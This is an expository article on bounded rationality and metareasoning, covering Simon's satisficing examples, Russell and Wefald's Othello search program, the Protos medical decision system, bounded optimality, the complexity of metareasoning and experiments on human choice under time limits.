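# Bounded rationality and heuristic valuation when time to deliberate is short

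## Choosing without comparing every option: Simon's house seller and chess player

Bounded rationality is the kind of rational choice possible for an agent with limited time, information and computing power, whether that agent is a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists work on the subject, and most trace it to Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978 and helped found artificial intelligence. The central idea comes from Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). The phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared two years later, according to *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024).

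An agent can choose by deliberation, working out the consequences of its options step by step and comparing them before acting. It can also use heuristic valuation, judging how good an option is by a quick rule, a feeling or a learned estimate. A shopper who adds up ten years of running costs for two refrigerators is deliberating, while one who buys the familiar brand is using a heuristic. Deliberation takes much longer as the number of options grows and the consequences extend further into the future. An agent in a hurry therefore has to decide how much to deliberate and what to substitute for the rest.

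### The standard picture of choice

Decision theory describes a choice by the options open to the agent, the outcomes that each option might bring, the probability of each outcome, and a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much the agent values it. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

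In this picture, a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the usual justification, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s. If an agent can rank every pair of gambles, never ranks them in a circle, and meets two further consistency conditions, then utilities can be assigned to the outcomes so that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

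Savage (1972, first published 1954) gives a small example in *Foundations of Statistics*. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The acts and consequences below are Savage's, and the utilities in brackets are illustrative.

| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs lost (0) |
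| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, good egg lost (7) | five-egg omelet (8) |

If one egg in ten is rotten, the bowl has an expected utility of 9.0, the saucer 8.8 and the bin 7.1, so the cook should use the bowl. If one egg in five is rotten, the bowl's expected utility falls to 8.0, below the saucer's 8.6, so the cook should use the saucer.

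The method works smoothly for the cook because there are only three acts and two states of the world to consider. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, wrote that in general an agent must know all the alternatives, be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how it will value those consequences now and later, and compare them on a single measure, however different in kind they are. Savage knew that nobody meets these conditions outside small problems. He wrote that the principle "Look before you leap", taken to its extreme, would have a person choose one plan for the whole of life, down to the smallest detail, in the light of everything that might happen. He called this "utterly ridiculous", and added that people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. His remedy was to apply the theory to a "small world",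 a deliberately narrow description of the problem. He could give no rule for choosing the small world, and left that to judgement and experience. *Making decisions in large worlds* accepts this limit and looks beyond Savage's theory for an account of choice in larger problems.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic so long as its predictions are accurate enough. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) identifies this as the point on which Simon parted from the economics of his day. If people act as if they maximised expected utility, an economist who wants to predict prices may not care how they do it. But an agent that has to act in the next ten seconds needs a process that can produce a choice in that time, and Simon wanted to know what that process could be.

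### The chess player

Chess involves no luck or hidden information, so it should suit deliberation better than most of life does. Simon estimated that sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations, which implies roughly thirty legal moves a turn. A machine that checked a billion variations every second would need about thirty million years to check them all.

Simon proposed that players use a procedure that takes much less calculation. The player sorts future positions only into won, drawn and lost, rather than grading them on a fine scale. She picks out some clearly won positions, perhaps ten moves ahead, then finds a move that seems to lead to one of them and examines the opponent's replies to that move alone. If a reply spoils the plan, she drops the move and tries another. If every reply still leads to a clearly won position, she plays the move without checking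 for a better one. In Simon's terms, she is looking for a "good" move rather than the "best" one. When he applied this kind of search to two middle-game positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations in each.

The evidence is thin, consisting of two chess positions that Simon analysed himself. An earlier draft, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (Simon, 1953), describes them as "combinations", which are forcing sequences in which one side's threats leave the other few sensible replies. The search would probably shrink much less in quiet positions, where no win is in sight and many replies are reasonable. Simon granted that the reduction depends on the game, because the search will seldom reach a clearly won position unless such positions make up a decent share of all won positions.

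The player still examines about a hundred lines, but she saves effort because she can stop each one when she recognises the position as won, without playing it out to checkmate. That recognition is heuristic valuation, and the short search would be useless without it. Simon also considered a general valuation function that gives any position a number between −1 and 1, but he preferred the coarse sorting because its criteria can be much less subtle.

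### The house seller

Simon's other example is a person selling a house who regards any price of $15,000 or more as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. Psychologists already called such a boundary the aspiration level, meaning the standard an option must meet for the agent to accept it. Satisficing, a word Simon introduced in 1956, means searching until an option meets that standard and then taking it.

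One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 both count as satisfactory prices, yet any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon's main answer was that the seller may never have both offers at once, because offers often come one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller then has to choose between $16,000 now and whatever may come later, and a well-placed aspiration level is a good way to make that choice.

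How well placed can be calculated. Suppose that every offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10,000 and 20,000 dollars, independently of the others, and that each offer costs the seller c dollars to wait for. Let r be the acceptance price. A further offer beats r with probability (20,000 − r)/10,000, and when it does, it beats r by (20,000 − r)/2 on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain from waiting for one more offer. At the best acceptance price that gain just equals the cost:

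(20,000 − r)² / 20,000 = c

A higher cost of waiting lowers the seller's standard, r, and shortens the search. If waiting costs 200 dollars an offer, r is 18,000 dollars. One offer in five reaches that level, so the seller will see five offers on average. If waiting costs 800 dollars an offer, r drops to 16,000 dollars, two offers in five reach it, and the seller will see 2.5 offers on average.

In the first case the accepted offers average 19,000 and the five waits cost 1,000, which leaves 18,000. This equals the acceptance price because the right acceptance price is the amount the seller can expect to net by waiting for further offers. She should refuse anything less and take anything more. *Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on the mathematics of when to stop, proves the rule for offers in general. It also shows that the acceptance price stays the same whether refused offers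 lapse or remain open. A refusal leaves the seller in the same position as before, so she has no reason to accept an offer she has already refused.

A deadline changes this. In the appendix to his 1955 article, Simon assumed that the house had to be sold by some final day and worked backwards from there. Suppose the range of offers is the same, one offer arrives each day and waiting costs nothing. On the last day the seller has to take whatever offer comes, which is worth 15,000 on average, so the day before she should refuse anything under 15,000. Those two days together are then worth 16,250, which becomes her acceptance price two days before the deadline. Three days before the deadline, it is about 16,950. Her acceptance price therefore falls as time runs out, and it falls fastest at the end. Mathematicians call selling with a limited number of offers the Cayley-Moser problem, and they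 are still refining it. *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers* (2025) lets offers arrive at random times and finds that the best policy then follows from a simple differential equation.

### When the seller does not know the odds

All of these calculations use the distribution of offers, which real sellers seldom know. Simon noted that his own formula required nearly complete information about every future offer. He suggested that a seller without that information will set her price quite high, watch the offers that come in, and move the price up or down until somebody meets it. Artinger and colleagues reduce this to three steps: set an aspiration level; search until an option meets it; if none does within a fixed period, change the level by a fixed amount and keep searching.

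The dollar example gives an idea of how much money a seller loses by knowing nothing about the distribution. She starts at 19,000, cuts her price by 1,000 after every three refusals, and stops cutting at 16,000. The table compares her average proceeds, after subtracting the costs of waiting, with those of three other sellers.

| What the seller does | Waiting costs 200 an offer | Waiting costs 800 an offer |
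|---|---|---|
| Takes the first offer | 14,800 | 14,200 |
| Collects a batch of the best fixed size (six offers, or three) and takes the highest | 17,370 | 15,100 |
| Accepts the first offer at or above the calculated r | 18,000 | 16,000 |
| Starts at 19,000 and lowers the price by steps | 17,760 | 14,380 |

When waiting is cheap, the stepwise rule earns only 240 dollars less than the calculated optimum, and it beats gathering six offers and comparing them all. When waiting is expensive, the same steps lower the price too slowly, and the rule does hardly better than taking the first offer. The starting price matters even more. A seller who wrongly thought offers could reach 40,000 dollars and started at 39,000 would refuse sixty offers before her price fell to a level any buyer would offer, which would cost her 12,000 dollars even when waiting is cheap. The rule requires no probabilities,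 but the seller must choose a sensible starting price and lower it at a pace that suits the cost of waiting.

Used-car dealers seem to have learned both. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) studied online prices and interviewed dealers. They found that 97% of 628 dealers start with a high price and lower it at intervals until the car sells. The dealers fit the starting price, the interval and the size of the cut to local conditions such as the number of competitors and population density. An earlier version of the study, *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market* (Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2016), reported first evidence that pricing this way can earn more under uncertainty than the strategy economic theory recommends.

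Satisficing has therefore come to mean two things, and Artinger and colleagues trace both to Simon's article. In the first, the agent knows the distribution of offers and the cost of waiting, so it can calculate its aspiration level, and satisficing is the best way to search. Economists adopted this reading from the 1960s on. Simon complained in his Nobel lecture that George Stigler, whose 1961 article made search a standard topic in economics, had poured the idea back into "the old bottle of classical utility maximization". In the second, the agent cannot calculate an optimum, either because it lacks this information or because the problem is too large for anyone to solve, and satisficing is a rule it can carry out. Whether the rule is a good one can be tested by comparing it with other rules in the same environment.

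The two readings are not sharply distinct. *Optimal Strategies for Selling an Asset* examines when the familiar results still hold for a seller who does not at first know the distribution of offers and updates her estimate of it with each one. *The Home Selling Problem* solves for the best list price and weekly adjustments, and fits that model to the complete transaction histories of 780 homes in England. A price that starts high and drifts down could therefore come from either kind of seller, and it may not be possible to tell which from sales records alone.

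In their survey, Artinger and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin that tracked how people search. Participants had to work out the value of each option from a string of numbers and record, at every moment, which option they currently preferred. They went through the options one by one, switched whenever they found a better one, and stopped at the first whose value passed some level. Satisficing in Simon's sense therefore appears to describe how people search, though other experiments in the survey suggest that with practice they come close to the best stopping rule.

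The second reading matters more for an agent short of time, because calculating r is itself deliberation and uses some of the time it is meant to save. Savage saw this difficulty in his own theory. He noted, in a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a person betting on a remote digit of π would strictly have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. He suspected that allowing for this cost would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. Programs that account for the resources their own computation uses address this problem directly.

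### Knowing what is good

An agent can use an aspiration level to decide when to stop looking, but must still judge how good each option is. The house seller doesn't have this problem, since an offer is already a number of dollars. Chess positions, jobs, strangers and medical treatments don't come with a number for their value, so an agent needs a fast way to value them if it is to satisfice quickly.

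Artinger and colleagues, like computer scientists, use "heuristic" to mean a simple procedure for deciding with limited information. The term does not imply error, although many psychologists have studied heuristics mainly for the mistakes they cause. In people, the quick judgement often takes the form of a feeling. Affect is a feeling that something is good or bad, such as slight unease about a dark street, and it can occur with or without a full emotion. An emotion, such as fear or anger, is a larger episode that is usually about something and involves the body, attention and an urge to act. In 1967, Simon proposed a theory of emotion as a signal that interrupts whatever the agent is doing.

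Artificial agents can learn to make quick judgements through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Many such programs learn a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation or an action. The −1 to 1 scale for chess positions that Simon set aside becomes a value function once a program learns it from the results of games. A program with a good value function can tell a promising position from a bad one in a single step.

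Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, work differently. They are large neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and they write one token at a time. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Since each token takes time to produce, the length of this reasoning roughly measures how long the model deliberates.

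Simon's problem divides into three questions. The first is whether an agent under time limits can rely on deliberation alone, or whether any workable procedure must use quick valuation somewhere, as the chess player's did. The second is what feelings contribute when people judge quickly, and whether judgement gets worse without feelings. The third is what designers should use in place of deliberation when an artificial agent cannot deliberate about every choice, and whether that substitute has to resemble an emotion.

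## A game-playing program that calculates whether to keep thinking

Savage saw that thinking has a downside, the time and effort it takes, but could not fit this into his theory. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, built a program called MGSS* that puts a number on that downside. It plays Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) treats each step of the program's search as a decision in the same sense as a move on the board, with a benefit and a downside.

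Computer scientists call this metareasoning, or reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop. The statistician I. J. Good had already proposed in 1968 that a chess program could control its search this way. He later used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility after accounting for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. Human chess players face the same problem when their time is limited, as do language models that must limit their reasoning.

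### What a search step is worth

A game program looks ahead by building a tree of positions from the current one, branching at every legal move. It can seldom follow the branches to the end of the game, so it scores the positions at the edge of the tree with an evaluation function, a formula that rates a position without searching further. It then works backwards, assuming that each player will pick the continuation best for them. The standard method, alpha-beta search, examines every line to a fixed depth, except for lines it can prove irrelevant to the choice. It searches to the same depth whether one move is obviously best or two are nearly equal.

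MGSS* has no fixed depth. It repeats the following steps:

1. Estimate the value of each legal move from the tree built so far, and note which move is best.
2. For each position at the edge of the tree, calculate how much the final choice is likely to improve if the program expands that position, meaning that it generates and scores the positions that can follow.
3. Subtract the cost of the time that the expansion would take.
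4. If any expansion still has a positive value, carry out the one with the highest value and return to step 1. If none does, play the best move.

The quantity left after step 3 is the value of computation: the expected improvement in the chosen action from one more piece of thinking, minus the cost of the time it takes. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's later book, gives it in this form:

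value of computation = expected (value of the move chosen afterwards − value of the move preferred now) − time cost

Thinking has value here only through the chance that the program will change its mind. Suppose that the best move so far has an estimated value of α, and that the program is considering whether to study some other move. Let p(x) be the probability density that the other move's estimate will be x after the study. If x turns out to be below α, the program plays the same move as before and gains nothing. If x is above α, it switches and gains x − α. The expected gain is therefore

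∫ (x − α) p(x) dx, taken over all x greater than α.

For example, suppose that move A has a value of 0.50 and move B a value of 0.45, and that studying B will revise its value to either 0.65 or 0.25 with equal chance. The program will then play B if its revised value is 0.65, and otherwise play A for 0.50. This raises the expected value of the best move from 0.50 to (0.65 + 0.50)/2 = 0.575, so studying B is worthwhile if the time it takes is worth less than 0.075.

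Studying A, the current favourite, can also be worthwhile. If a closer look would revise its value to 0.60 or 0.40, the program would switch to B in the bad case and gain 0.05, for an expected gain of 0.025. A third move valued at 0.25, which further study would revise to 0.45 or 0.05, isn't worth any time. Its value is as uncertain as B's, but neither revision would make it the best move.

Calculating these gains for every position in a large tree would itself be slow, so much of Russell and Wefald's work went into avoiding it. They proved theorems that identify positions that cannot affect the choice. For instance, if one of the opponent's replies to B already limits B's value to 0.48, nothing the program discovers about the other replies can raise B's value above A's, so it can ignore them.

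The program still relies on heuristic valuation in two places. The estimates it compares come from an evaluation function that scores each position without working out the consequences. To predict the value of further search, it uses probabilities for how a score will change, which come from statistics that the researchers gathered from Othello positions. The designer must also decide how many evaluation points a second is worth, since the rules of Othello don't specify this.

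### The Othello matches

Russell and Wefald reported that MGSS* soundly beat an alpha-beta program while expanding significantly fewer positions, although both used the same evaluation function. Russell gave detailed results for an improved version, MGSS2, in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990; online 2013). MGSS* had to generate all the successors of a position together. MGSS2 evaluates whether to generate each one separately, so it can stop partway through a position once the remaining successors are not worth the time.

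MGSS2 played against alpha-beta search at depths 2 and 6, again with the same evaluation function on both sides. The games began from different randomly generated positions, and the programs took turns playing black. For each match, Russell adjusted the time cost so that MGSS2 would play at least as well as its opponent, then compared how many positions each side had examined.

| Opponent | Wins, MGSS2 to alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
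|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, depth 2 | 8–8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| Alpha-beta, depth 6 | 6–2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

MGSS2 examined about one-fifth as many positions as the shallow search and about one-sixtieth as many as the deep one. The difference grows with depth because most of the positions a deep uniform search examines are on lines that have no real chance of changing the choice of move.

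The win counts are much weaker evidence than the position counts. If two players were equally strong, a given one would score 6–2 or better about one time in seven, and Russell called the results preliminary. In *Rational partial state-graph search*, a survey of this line of research, Frank points out that MGSS* did better for a given number of positions, but not necessarily for a given amount of computing time. MGSS* took longer to handle each position, and its running time grew faster than the size of its tree. An alpha-beta program does so little work per position that it can examine many unnecessary ones without losing much time.

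### Where looking one step ahead fails

MGSS stands for "meta-greedy, single-step". The program calculates the value of each expansion as if it had to move immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald adopted this assumption to make the calculation manageable, but showed in the same paper that it is untenable in general.

Moves A and B again have values of 0.50 and 0.45, but each step of study now moves B's estimate by only 0.04 up or down. After one step, B will be at 0.49 or 0.41. Both are below 0.50, so the calculated gain is zero and the program stops, however little time the step takes. Two steps would have a one in four chance of raising B to 0.53, which is 0.03 better than A, so the expected gain from two steps is 0.0075.

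A program that looked two steps ahead would not always need to take both steps. If the first step lowered B to 0.41, the program would stop, since one more step could not bring B back above A. It would take one and a half steps on average, so deliberation would be worth starting whenever each step used time worth less than 0.005. The single-step program would miss this opportunity.

In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) studied agents that can run simulations to estimate the value of each option, where each simulation subtracts a fixed amount c from the agent's result. They proved that the single-step rule can stop too early but never too late, because whenever it recommends another simulation, the best possible rule also recommends continuing. They also found that the average number of simulations under the best rule is at most the value of perfect information divided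 by c. For example, if knowing the true value of every move would raise the expected result by 0.10, and each simulation subtracts 0.001, the best rule runs at most 100 simulations on average. It can run more than that for a single decision if the evidence keeps returning to a tie between moves.

The same paper offers a compromise, the "blinkered" rule, which looks many steps ahead but considers only one option at a time. The work therefore grows only in proportion to the number of options. In tests with 25 options, the blinkered rule clearly beat the single-step rule, which often got stuck like the program that could move B by only 0.04.

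Hay and colleagues then tried a related method in Go. They modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose its first-level simulations by their estimated value, stop when no further simulation seemed worth running, and save the unused simulations for later moves. On a nine-by-nine board, this version won 64% of its games against the ordinary one when each had a nominal budget of 10,000 simulations a move. The advantage was largest at intermediate budgets. With few simulations, stopping early led to poor moves, and with very many, the saved ones added little. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 games, so the results are much firmer evidence than the Othello matches that estimating whether more computation is worthwhile can improve play.

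### When delay does harm

Unlike an Othello position, a patient who can't breathe gets worse while the program thinks. Eric Horvitz and colleagues built a system called Protos to study decisions that must be made while the situation worsens. In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 1991; online 2013), the utility of an outcome depends on both what the agent does and when it acts.

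Horvitz and Rutledge measured the harm of delaying treatment by asking an emergency physician to imagine an instant cure that carries some probability of immediate, painless death. The physician stated the probability at which he would be indifferent between the cure and ordinary treatment after a given delay. The difference between his answers for an earlier and a later treatment is the harm of waiting, which Horvitz and Rutledge expressed in micromorts, or one-in-a-million chances of death.

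Protos has to choose between two treatments without knowing which of two conditions the patient has. It calculates an upper and a lower bound on the probability of one condition, and the bounds draw closer together as it computes. Treating for that condition is the better choice if its probability is above a threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that treating a sick patient is worth 0.9 and leaving one untreated 0.3, while treating a healthy patient is worth 0.6 and leaving one alone 1.0. The threshold is then 0.4. If delay reduces the value of treating a sick patient to 0.7, the threshold rises to 0.5. Protos therefore has to work out whether the probability is above or below a threshold that changes as it takes time to compute.

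In one test case, Protos had to decide whether to recommend a dangerous ventilation therapy for a possible respiratory emergency. It stopped calculating after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy. A full calculation later confirmed that choice. When the researchers reduced the penalty for delay, Protos calculated for 40 seconds, reached the same recommendation, and proved that further calculation could not change it.

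Another case involved a patient with very low blood pressure, caused by either heart failure or a loss of fluid. The treatments conflict, since one removes fluid and the other adds it, and the wrong one can kill. Protos reasoned for 115 seconds and recommended treating for heart failure. When the researchers lowered the patient's blood pressure further, Protos raised the rate at which that treatment lost value from 0.1% to 0.8% a second, and made the same recommendation after 30 seconds. At the higher rate, the treatment would have lost about 60% of its value in 115 seconds, compared with about 21% in 30 seconds.

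The cases were simplified, and one of the researchers, a physician, supplied the utilities. Other algorithms could have solved the problems exactly in less time than Protos's method needed to finish, but the researchers chose a slow method because its bounds tighten predictably. The cases show how a stopping rule responds to urgency, but they don't establish that such a system would help in an emergency room.

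The single-step estimate also caused problems here. Horvitz and Rutledge saw the value of further computation fall to zero and then become positive again, and they found cases in which faster decay made the system think for longer because the threshold moved with the bounds and stayed between them. An unlucky agent could keep estimating a positive value for the next step while its prospects steadily worsened. Hay and colleagues' guarantee against stopping too late assumes a fixed cost for each computation, and that assumption fails when a patient is deteriorating.

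Protos could stop after 20 or 115 seconds because it had a usable answer at every moment. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithms" for procedures that an agent can interrupt at any time and whose answers tend to improve the longer they run. A simple example is a chess program that searches one move deep, then two, then three, and remembers the best move from the last completed search. A performance profile is a graph of an algorithm's answer quality against its running time.

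Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, give an example of why an early answer matters. An agent has three rules for choosing an action. The first takes 2 seconds and yields an action worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and yields 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and yields 0.7. If the agent knows it has 8 seconds, it should run only the 7-second rule. But suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and an agent with no answer gets nothing. Running the 7-second rule alone is then worth 0.21 on average, because the deadline arrives first seven times in ten. Running the 2-second rule and then the 5-second rule is worth 0.25, so an agent that doesn't know how long it has does better with less accurate rules that finish sooner.

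### Deciding how long to decide

An old objection is that calculating whether to keep thinking also takes time, so an agent that accounts for all the time it uses should first calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end. The economist Sidney Winter raised it in 1975 against the idea that firms gather the most profitable amount of information. A firm would need information to work out that amount, and it might pay too much for it. Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser analysed the regress formally in 1988. Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that under some conditions the endless series of decisions can be reduced to one well-defined problem. This answers the charge of incoherence, but a real agent would still have a great deal to compute.

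The regress also appears in practical work on planning. Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, consider agents such as a Mars rover that must plan while a sandstorm approaches. The rover can either act on its current plan or keep improving the plan while the world changes around it. The best choice depends on the state of the world and on how far the planner has got. They proved that finding the best policy for thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than planning itself, meaning that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the work of planning. However, their method sets up the problem by running the planner to the end and recording every step. By then the rover would already have its plan, and the storm might have arrived. They conclude that the agent would need to divide its time between planning and metareasoning, and deciding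 how to divide it is another problem of the same kind.

One way to stop the regress is for the designer to fix where it ends. MGSS* and Protos each have a single level of metareasoning, which applies a fixed formula that takes little computation, without first calculating whether to apply it. Protos includes the small amount of time the formula takes when it calculates the loss from delay. An older report, *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990; online 2021), examines how to divide time between metareasoning and the reasoning it controls. Limiting metareasoning to a twentieth of the available time limits how much time it can waste, but a bad formula could still do much more harm by stopping the search at the wrong moment.

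An agent can also learn its stopping rule from experience. Russell suggested measuring how much each type of computation has improved past decisions, then using those averages in place of long formulas. The Go program worked partly in this way, since Hay and colleagues found its stopping threshold by playing calibration games at different settings. Learning takes far more computation than a single decision, but the agent can do it before the clock starts. The learned rule may be wrong in situations that differ from those the agent learned from.

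Russell and Subramanian give the most thorough reply, which is to change what counts as rational. They distinguish four standards:

| Standard | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, with no delay for thinking |
| Calculative rationality | The agent eventually finds the action that was best when it began to think |
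| Metalevel rationality | The agent makes the best choice of computations and action for each decision |
| Bounded optimality | The agent runs the program that performs best on its machine, in its environment |

No real machine can meet the first standard outside trivial problems. A chess program can meet the second and still be useless, because it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find the right move. The third ignores the time needed to choose the computations, so the regress applies to it in full. For the fourth, let V(l, M, E) be the average utility that program l earns on machine M in the set of environments E. The bounded-optimal program is the l with the highest V of all the programs M can run.

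Such a program must exist, because a machine with finite memory can hold only a finite number of programs. Russell gives the same reason in the interview *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017). The regress doesn't arise, because V already accounts for all the time the program uses, including time spent on deliberation and metareasoning. If the time saved by a crude stopping rule is worth more than the quality lost, the program that uses the rule scores higher. The agent never has to justify the rule while making a decision.

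The designer still has to find the program, and the definition gives little help. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million programs, and Russell and Subramanian did not identify which one plays the best chess. They could prove their results only for very simple agents, which run a fixed sequence of rules like those in the example above. The best program also depends on which environments the designer has in mind and how likely each one is. Bounded optimality moves the hard thinking from the agent to the designer or a learning process, which usually have more time.

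They also describe a method that avoids some of this dependence. An agent that doesn't know its deadline can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and give the latest answer when time runs out. Because the times double, its longest completed run was always allotted more than a quarter of the total time elapsed. On a machine four times as fast, this agent therefore does at least as well, whenever time runs out, as an agent on the original machine that knew the deadline in advance. That is a modest loss of speed, given that the agent doesn't have to calculate how long to think.

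The method needs a signal that the deadline has come. If there is no deadline but time costs money, the agent also needs a threshold for when an answer is good enough. Russell and Subramanian supply this threshold from outside the method and call it an aspiration level, the term Simon used for the house seller's acceptance price.

### What the hardness results mean

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how quickly the work of solving it grows as the problem gets larger. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. A standard example is the knapsack problem, in which the task is to determine whether some selection of items fits under a weight limit and reaches a target value. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem quickly. PSPACE-hard problems are at least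 as hard as everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time, and are probably harder than the knapsack problem.

Planning under uncertainty is manageable when the planner has a complete list of the possible states of the world, because the work grows as a fixed power of the list's length. But just thirty true-or-false facts produce about a billion states. If the planner has only a compact description of those facts, even deciding whether a good enough plan exists belongs to a class of problems thought to be well beyond NP.

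Metareasoning can be just as hard. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) analysed three versions. In one, a newspaper company has from midnight until 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes of its truck fleets in three cities, and it knows exactly how much money each hour of computing would save for each fleet. The best use of the five hours saves 2.5 units, for instance with three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, the company should instead spend all six on the third city, which saves 4. Dividing the time is NP-complete in general, meaning that it is NP-hard and proposed answers are quick to check.

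In another version, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper at three different sites, or not dig at all, and has time for only a few tests. With five units of time, it should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold next, because only gold would be better. If it doesn't, it should test for copper. Choosing which option to test first is NP-hard when there are many options, even though each test is simple. In the last version, which is PSPACE-hard, the agent chooses a sequence of questions to find out what situation it is in, such as whether the gap in front of it is a staircase, a hole or a canyon.

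The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues have argued that settling for an approximation or a heuristic instead of the best solution does not by itself make a bounded agent's task tractable. For many hard problems, including calculating probabilities in the kind of network that Protos used, even finding an answer guaranteed to be close to the best is NP-hard. A heuristic may be fast, but it then solves a different problem from the original, and whoever proposes it has to say which problem it solves and when its answers are good.

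Satisficing is open to the same criticism. In Conitzer and Sandholm's newspaper problem, the task is to decide whether the company can save at least a given amount. That amount is an aspiration level, yet the problem is still NP-complete. A low target may be easy to reach, but replacing "best" with "good enough" does not by itself remove the difficulty.

The results concern the worst cases of a problem as its size grows. They rule out a fast method that works for every case, but they don't show that any particular decision is hard. A company with three fleets and 300 minutes to divide between them can find the best division with about 90,000 additions, which a computer finishes almost instantly. The newspaper problem becomes hard only with many fleets and an enormous number of time steps. Hay and colleagues also found an easy case, in which an agent compares an option of known value with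 an uncertain one about which it knows nothing at first. The best rule then never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. At a cost of 0.001, the limit is 247, few enough for a computer to work out the whole rule in advance. Conitzer and Sandholm wrote that they meant their results only to show that the policies decision theory recommends are not always feasible, not to argue against metareasoning.

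Whether a quick method will work therefore depends on the structure of the decisions the agent faces. The most useful structure is diminishing returns. If each extra minute on a fleet's routes always saves less than the minute before, the newspaper problem becomes easy, and the company can give each minute to whichever fleet would gain most from it. MGSS* uses the same greedy, one-step reasoning. Conitzer and Sandholm warn that real algorithms often break this pattern. Many spend their first minutes on preparation that improves nothing, and some stall, then improve again after switching methods. A one-step rule would stop running an algorithm during its preparation.

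## How people shorten their planning: timed puzzles, online chess and decision trees

MGSS* and Protos used a formula to decide when to stop computing. People also have to stop thinking at some point, but they have no such formula. To study when and how people stop, some psychologists vary the time available and record what people choose. Others measure whether people think longer when more thought would help more, or work out which parts of a plan people never consider.

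### Puzzles with a few seconds to solve them

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) gave 30 people the same puzzles under different time limits. Each puzzle showed six patches in a ring. Participants had to colour three circles in the middle black or white so that every patch matched at least one circle in both position and colour. Only one of the eight possible answers was right. After 90 practice trials of ten seconds each, participants did 285 test trials that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. They did not know in advance how long a trial would last, so they could not plan their time.

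The researchers modelled the chance that a person gives answer a as

p(a) proportional to p₀(a) × exp(β U(a))

Here the prior, p₀(a), is how strongly the person favours answer a before considering the puzzle. U(a) is how good that answer is for this puzzle, and β measures how much deliberation the person can manage. When β is zero, the person chooses according to the prior alone. As β grows, they become more likely to choose the best answer.

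Suppose a person chooses between two options with utilities 1 and 0, and her prior is 0.2 for the better option and 0.8 for the worse. At β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × 2.72 = 0.54 for the better option and 0.8 for the worse, so she picks the better one about 40% of the time. At β = 3, she picks it 83% of the time. She picks the worse option more often than the better one until β reaches about 1.4.

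The formula comes from maximising expected utility minus a penalty for departing from the prior. The penalty is divided by β, so it shrinks when the person has more time. In the example with β = 1, always choosing the better option would give a utility of 1 but a penalty of 1.61, while following the prior would give 0.20 with no penalty. Choosing the better option 40% of the time gives 0.30 after the penalty, which is the maximum.

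In the experiment, β rose with every increase in time, but each doubling of the time added only about the same amount. The model's average prediction error was small, at 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a version without the prior. This comparison is the most informative result, because the version without a prior implies that people with no time choose at random. The participants instead drifted towards the answer that had most often been right, and towards all black or all white.

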